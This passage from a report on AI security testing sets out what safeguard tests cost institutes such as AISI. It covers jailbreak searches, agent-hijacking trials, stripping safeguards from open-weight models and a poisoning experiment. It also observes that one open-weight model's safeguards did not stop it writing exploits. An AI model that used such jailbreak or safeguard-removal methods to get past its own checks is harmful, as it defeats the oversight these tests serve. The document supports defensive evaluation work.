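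These budgets cover more than testing. According to its *About* page, AISI has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. They also study alignment, persuasion and how society can prepare for AI, among other things. Safeguards are one of seven example research areas listed on the page. If the staff were divided evenly among these areas, about 14 people would work on safeguards.

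AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers. Its £5 million Challenge Fund awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its Alignment Project had reached £27 million by February 2026, with part of the money coming from other funders, according to AISI's *Blog*. These grants may produce better test methods, but they don't pay anyone to attack a company's next model.

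The EU's AI Office had about 140 staff in 2026, according to Agence Europe. Only one of its units is devoted to AI safety. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth €9.08 million for outside technical help with assessing models.

AISI also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. It can use them to run and retrain open-weight models, or to do experiments like the one on poisoned training data. The computers are less useful for testing closed models, which run on the company's own servers. To test those, the institute has to pay for each query or get free use from the company. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A testing institute that accepted credits on this scale would depend on the companies it tests.

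### What makes a security test expensive

Companies pay much more for the same skills. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top of that range is about $195,000 at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic has advertised research jobs on its red team at more than $300,000. In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, though that is a senior management post. AISI has still recruited people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay evidently isn't all that attracts them.

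The hardest people to find are those who know both a field such as virology and how to attack a model. A good jailbreaker without biological training can't tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory, and a virologist may never get the model to answer. An institute can pair two specialists, but each test then takes two people's time.

Secure facilities add to the cost, because the institute has to protect working jailbreaks, dangerous answers and sometimes an unreleased model. Staff who handle classified material need security clearance, which can take months, and they can't simply download a new tool onto a classified computer. The extra controls on AISI's cyber tests since the 2026 incident also take staff time.

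Spending on model fees and computing varies widely between tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. A single pass through one benchmark with a frontier model can cost $2,829. In another project, the cost of identical tasks differed 33-fold depending on how the testers set up the agent.

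### Larger computing budgets change the results

Testers normally limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. In March 2026 AISI and the testing company Irregular explained that these limits used to matter little, because many models soon got stuck and extra tokens were mostly wasted. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved more hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. They solved about 8% of its short hacking problems only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took 50 million. They completed a simulated corporate network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, only with at least 30 million.

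AISI also estimated the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about 2.9 months. A government relying on tests with the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

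More tokens don't improve results on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

Extra computing power should help an AI agent that attacks safeguards, since it can see whether each attempt worked. If such an agent fails with a small computing budget, the institute has learned little about an attacker with a larger one. The institute should raise the budget in steps and report the success rate at each step. If the rate is still rising at the end, the final figure is only a lower bound.

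Large token budgets can be affordable. A summary of the March study, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10 and the maximum at $60. But AISI found that tasks that would take a person a week need billions of tokens. At the same average price, a 5-billion-token run would cost about $1,000, and ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost about $200,000.

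### When to stop a test

An institute can save some of this money by not repeating measurements that are already precise. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a free tool that stops sampling when the range of plausible values for a score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistical method, which combines information across tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty.

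The saving arises because some scores take many more trials to measure than others. To estimate a success rate p to within a margin m, a tester needs roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

independent trials. For a margin of five percentage points, that is about 384 trials if p is 50% but only 73 if p is 95%. A tester who plans 384 trials for everything wastes most of them on the easy cases. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores.

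Stopping early is riskier in security tests because they often look for rare successes. After 60 failed attacks, a tester can put the success rate below about 5%, but 94% of such tests would miss an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts. AISI's tool includes a safeguard that requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. An institute that wants to claim a rate below 0.1% should still plan for about 3,000 independent attempts, even if the tool recommends fewer.

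Neither stopping rule suits an expert who learns from each failure. The expert's success rate may be zero for 30 hours and then jump after one good idea, so a stable result at hour 20 is not a good reason to stop.

### The time before a release

The time available for testing varies widely. AISI had about three months to work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. The US order of June 2026 envisages at most 30 days of early access for the government. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot launched the model as a service, and could run only some of their cyber tests.

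The window limits what a tester can claim. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour, and needs T hours on average. The chance of finding none in H hours is

e^(−H/T)

which falls to 5% when H is about three times T. Two experts working 40 hours each for one week have 80 hours. If both fail, the institute can say with 95% confidence that T is more than about 27 hours. With four weeks it could say more than 107 hours. To support a claim of 1,000 hours, it would need about 3,000 hours of failed attempts.

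More staff and computing power can partly make up for a short testing period. Ten experts can search for flaws in parallel, and a thousand copies of an automated test can run at once. But attempts that build on earlier ones have to happen in sequence, as do rounds in which the institute reports a flaw, the company fixes it and the institute tests again. If each round takes a week, a 30-day testing period allows about four, however many people the institute employs.

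Releases also come quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. An institute that spent three months on each model would still have been testing the first when the second came out.

### Why results go out of date

A test result applies only to the version tested, and a company may change its product at any time. If it makes relevant changes at random times, once every six weeks on average, the chance that a three-month-old result still applies to the current product is e^(−13/6), or about 11%.

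OpenAI, for example, revised its system card for Astra several times in September 2026. It corrected health scores after finding a mistake in the test setup, updated some alignment tests, and added an appendix about its new always-on agents. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be correct.

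Two users may get different behaviour from a model even on the same day. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester might therefore face a stricter model after a day of failed jailbreaks than an attacker with a new account would.

Tests also become outdated. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

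Retesting a known attack takes much less time than repeating a search that found none. If an institute found a jailbreak in June, it can run the same attack in September and learn within minutes whether it still works. If it found nothing in June, it has to search again, with new ideas, to find out whether the September version is as strong. An institute should keep every successful attack, rerun the collection after each known change, and reserve its experts' time for products that have changed a lot.

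### A small institute's budget for one year

Suppose a small institute has $2.5 million a year for testing, roughly a third of what Canada's institute gets for all its work. All the figures in this table are assumptions.

| Spending | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight staff | Average salary of $150,000, plus 30% for pensions, taxes and insurance | $1,560,000 |
| Secure office and servers | Fixed sum | $300,000 |
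| Outside specialists, mostly in biology | 1,000 hours at $200 | $200,000 |
| Model fees, rented computing and prizes | The remainder | $440,000 |

Six of the eight are testers, who each work 1,600 hours a year. If half their time goes on building tools, training and writing reports, 4,800 hours remain for tests. They could use them like this:

| Test | Amount in one year | Staff hours | Fees and computing |
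|---|---|---|---|
| Search for jailbreaks with static attacks | 12 rounds, one model each | 960 | $60,000 |
| Expert attacks from ordinary accounts | 6 products | 720 | $12,000 |
| Agent hijacking | 6 agents, 3,000 attempts each | 900 | $33,000 |
| Removing safeguards from open-weight models | 4 models | 800 | $40,000 |
| Rerunning old attacks after changes | 24 times | 480 | $24,000 |
| Hacking ability of jailbroken agents | 3 models, 400 runs each | 450 | $12,000 |
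| Total | | 4,310 | $181,000 |

Three of the prices come from published work. FAR.AI spent about $5,000 on random search against Gemini. The hijacking figure is based on the $1.84 per agent run in Hugging Face's example, and the figure for the last test is based on the average of $10 for 50 million tokens. The other prices and all the staff hours are assumptions. Removing one open-weight model's safeguards may cost about $1,200, but the budget allows $10,000 per model to try several methods and pay for hosting.

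After these tests, the institute has $259,000 left but only 490 hours of staff time, so time is the tighter limit. It could put up $40,000 in prizes for a public hijacking contest, as Gray Swan did, and pay a contractor to run it.

Salaries therefore affect the plan far more than model fees do. If the average salary were $400,000, closer to what companies pay, the staff budget would cover three people instead of eight. If all the fees doubled, the institute could still afford every test in the table.

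Several tests would not fit:

- OpenAI's automated jailbreak search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost $1.4 million.
- Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. On that basis, repeating the 72-model poisoning experiment would take about 470,000 hours on A100 chips running at half their top speed, or more than $900,000.
- A claim that experts need 1,000 hours to break a product would use up almost two-thirds of the year's testing hours on that one product.
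- Three months of attack and repair with a company would occupy four testers for 1,600 hours, a third of the total.
- A bank-style penetration test would cost about $600,000, so the company would have to pay for it.

An automated attack like AISI's is a borderline case. The queries cost a few hundred dollars, but two people would spend a total of 800 hours over three months working on the software, so the institute would have to drop another test.

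### How much red-teaming AI agents can do

If staff hours are the main constraint, an institute has a strong reason to give work to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-Red found more working hijacks than human contestants did in the same scenarios.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. It had kept these attackers out of training, and it reports that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. When an attacker was allowed n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. An institute could use the same scoring rule, which represents a real attacker, who can keep trying, better than an average over single attempts does.

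Automated searches still miss attacks that people find, as AISI's experts showed with GPT-5.6. In FAR.AI's test, 77% of the attacks that an experienced red-teamer assembled against Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of those drawn at random. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Random drawing is a crude form of automation, and a good AI attacker would surely do better, but the gap shows how much searching a skilled person's choice of starting points can save.

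A good attacking model is also hard to get. Companies keep their strongest attacking models private, and a commercial model may refuse to write attacks. An open-weight model avoids both problems. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits in AISI and CAISI's tests, so a small institute could probably use it to write attacks without anyone's permission. But a model that can hack a network may still be poor at jailbreaking, so the institute would first have to try it on systems with known weaknesses.

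People also have to check what the agents report. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely. Biology answers are harder to check than hacking results, because a program can confirm that an exploit ran but a specialist still has to check an answer about growing a virus.

In the example budget, agents could do much of the static search, the hijacking tests and the reruns. If they halved the staff hours for those three tasks, the institute would save 1,170 hours, enough for nine more expert tests of 120 hours each. That would more than double the number of products its staff attack by hand.
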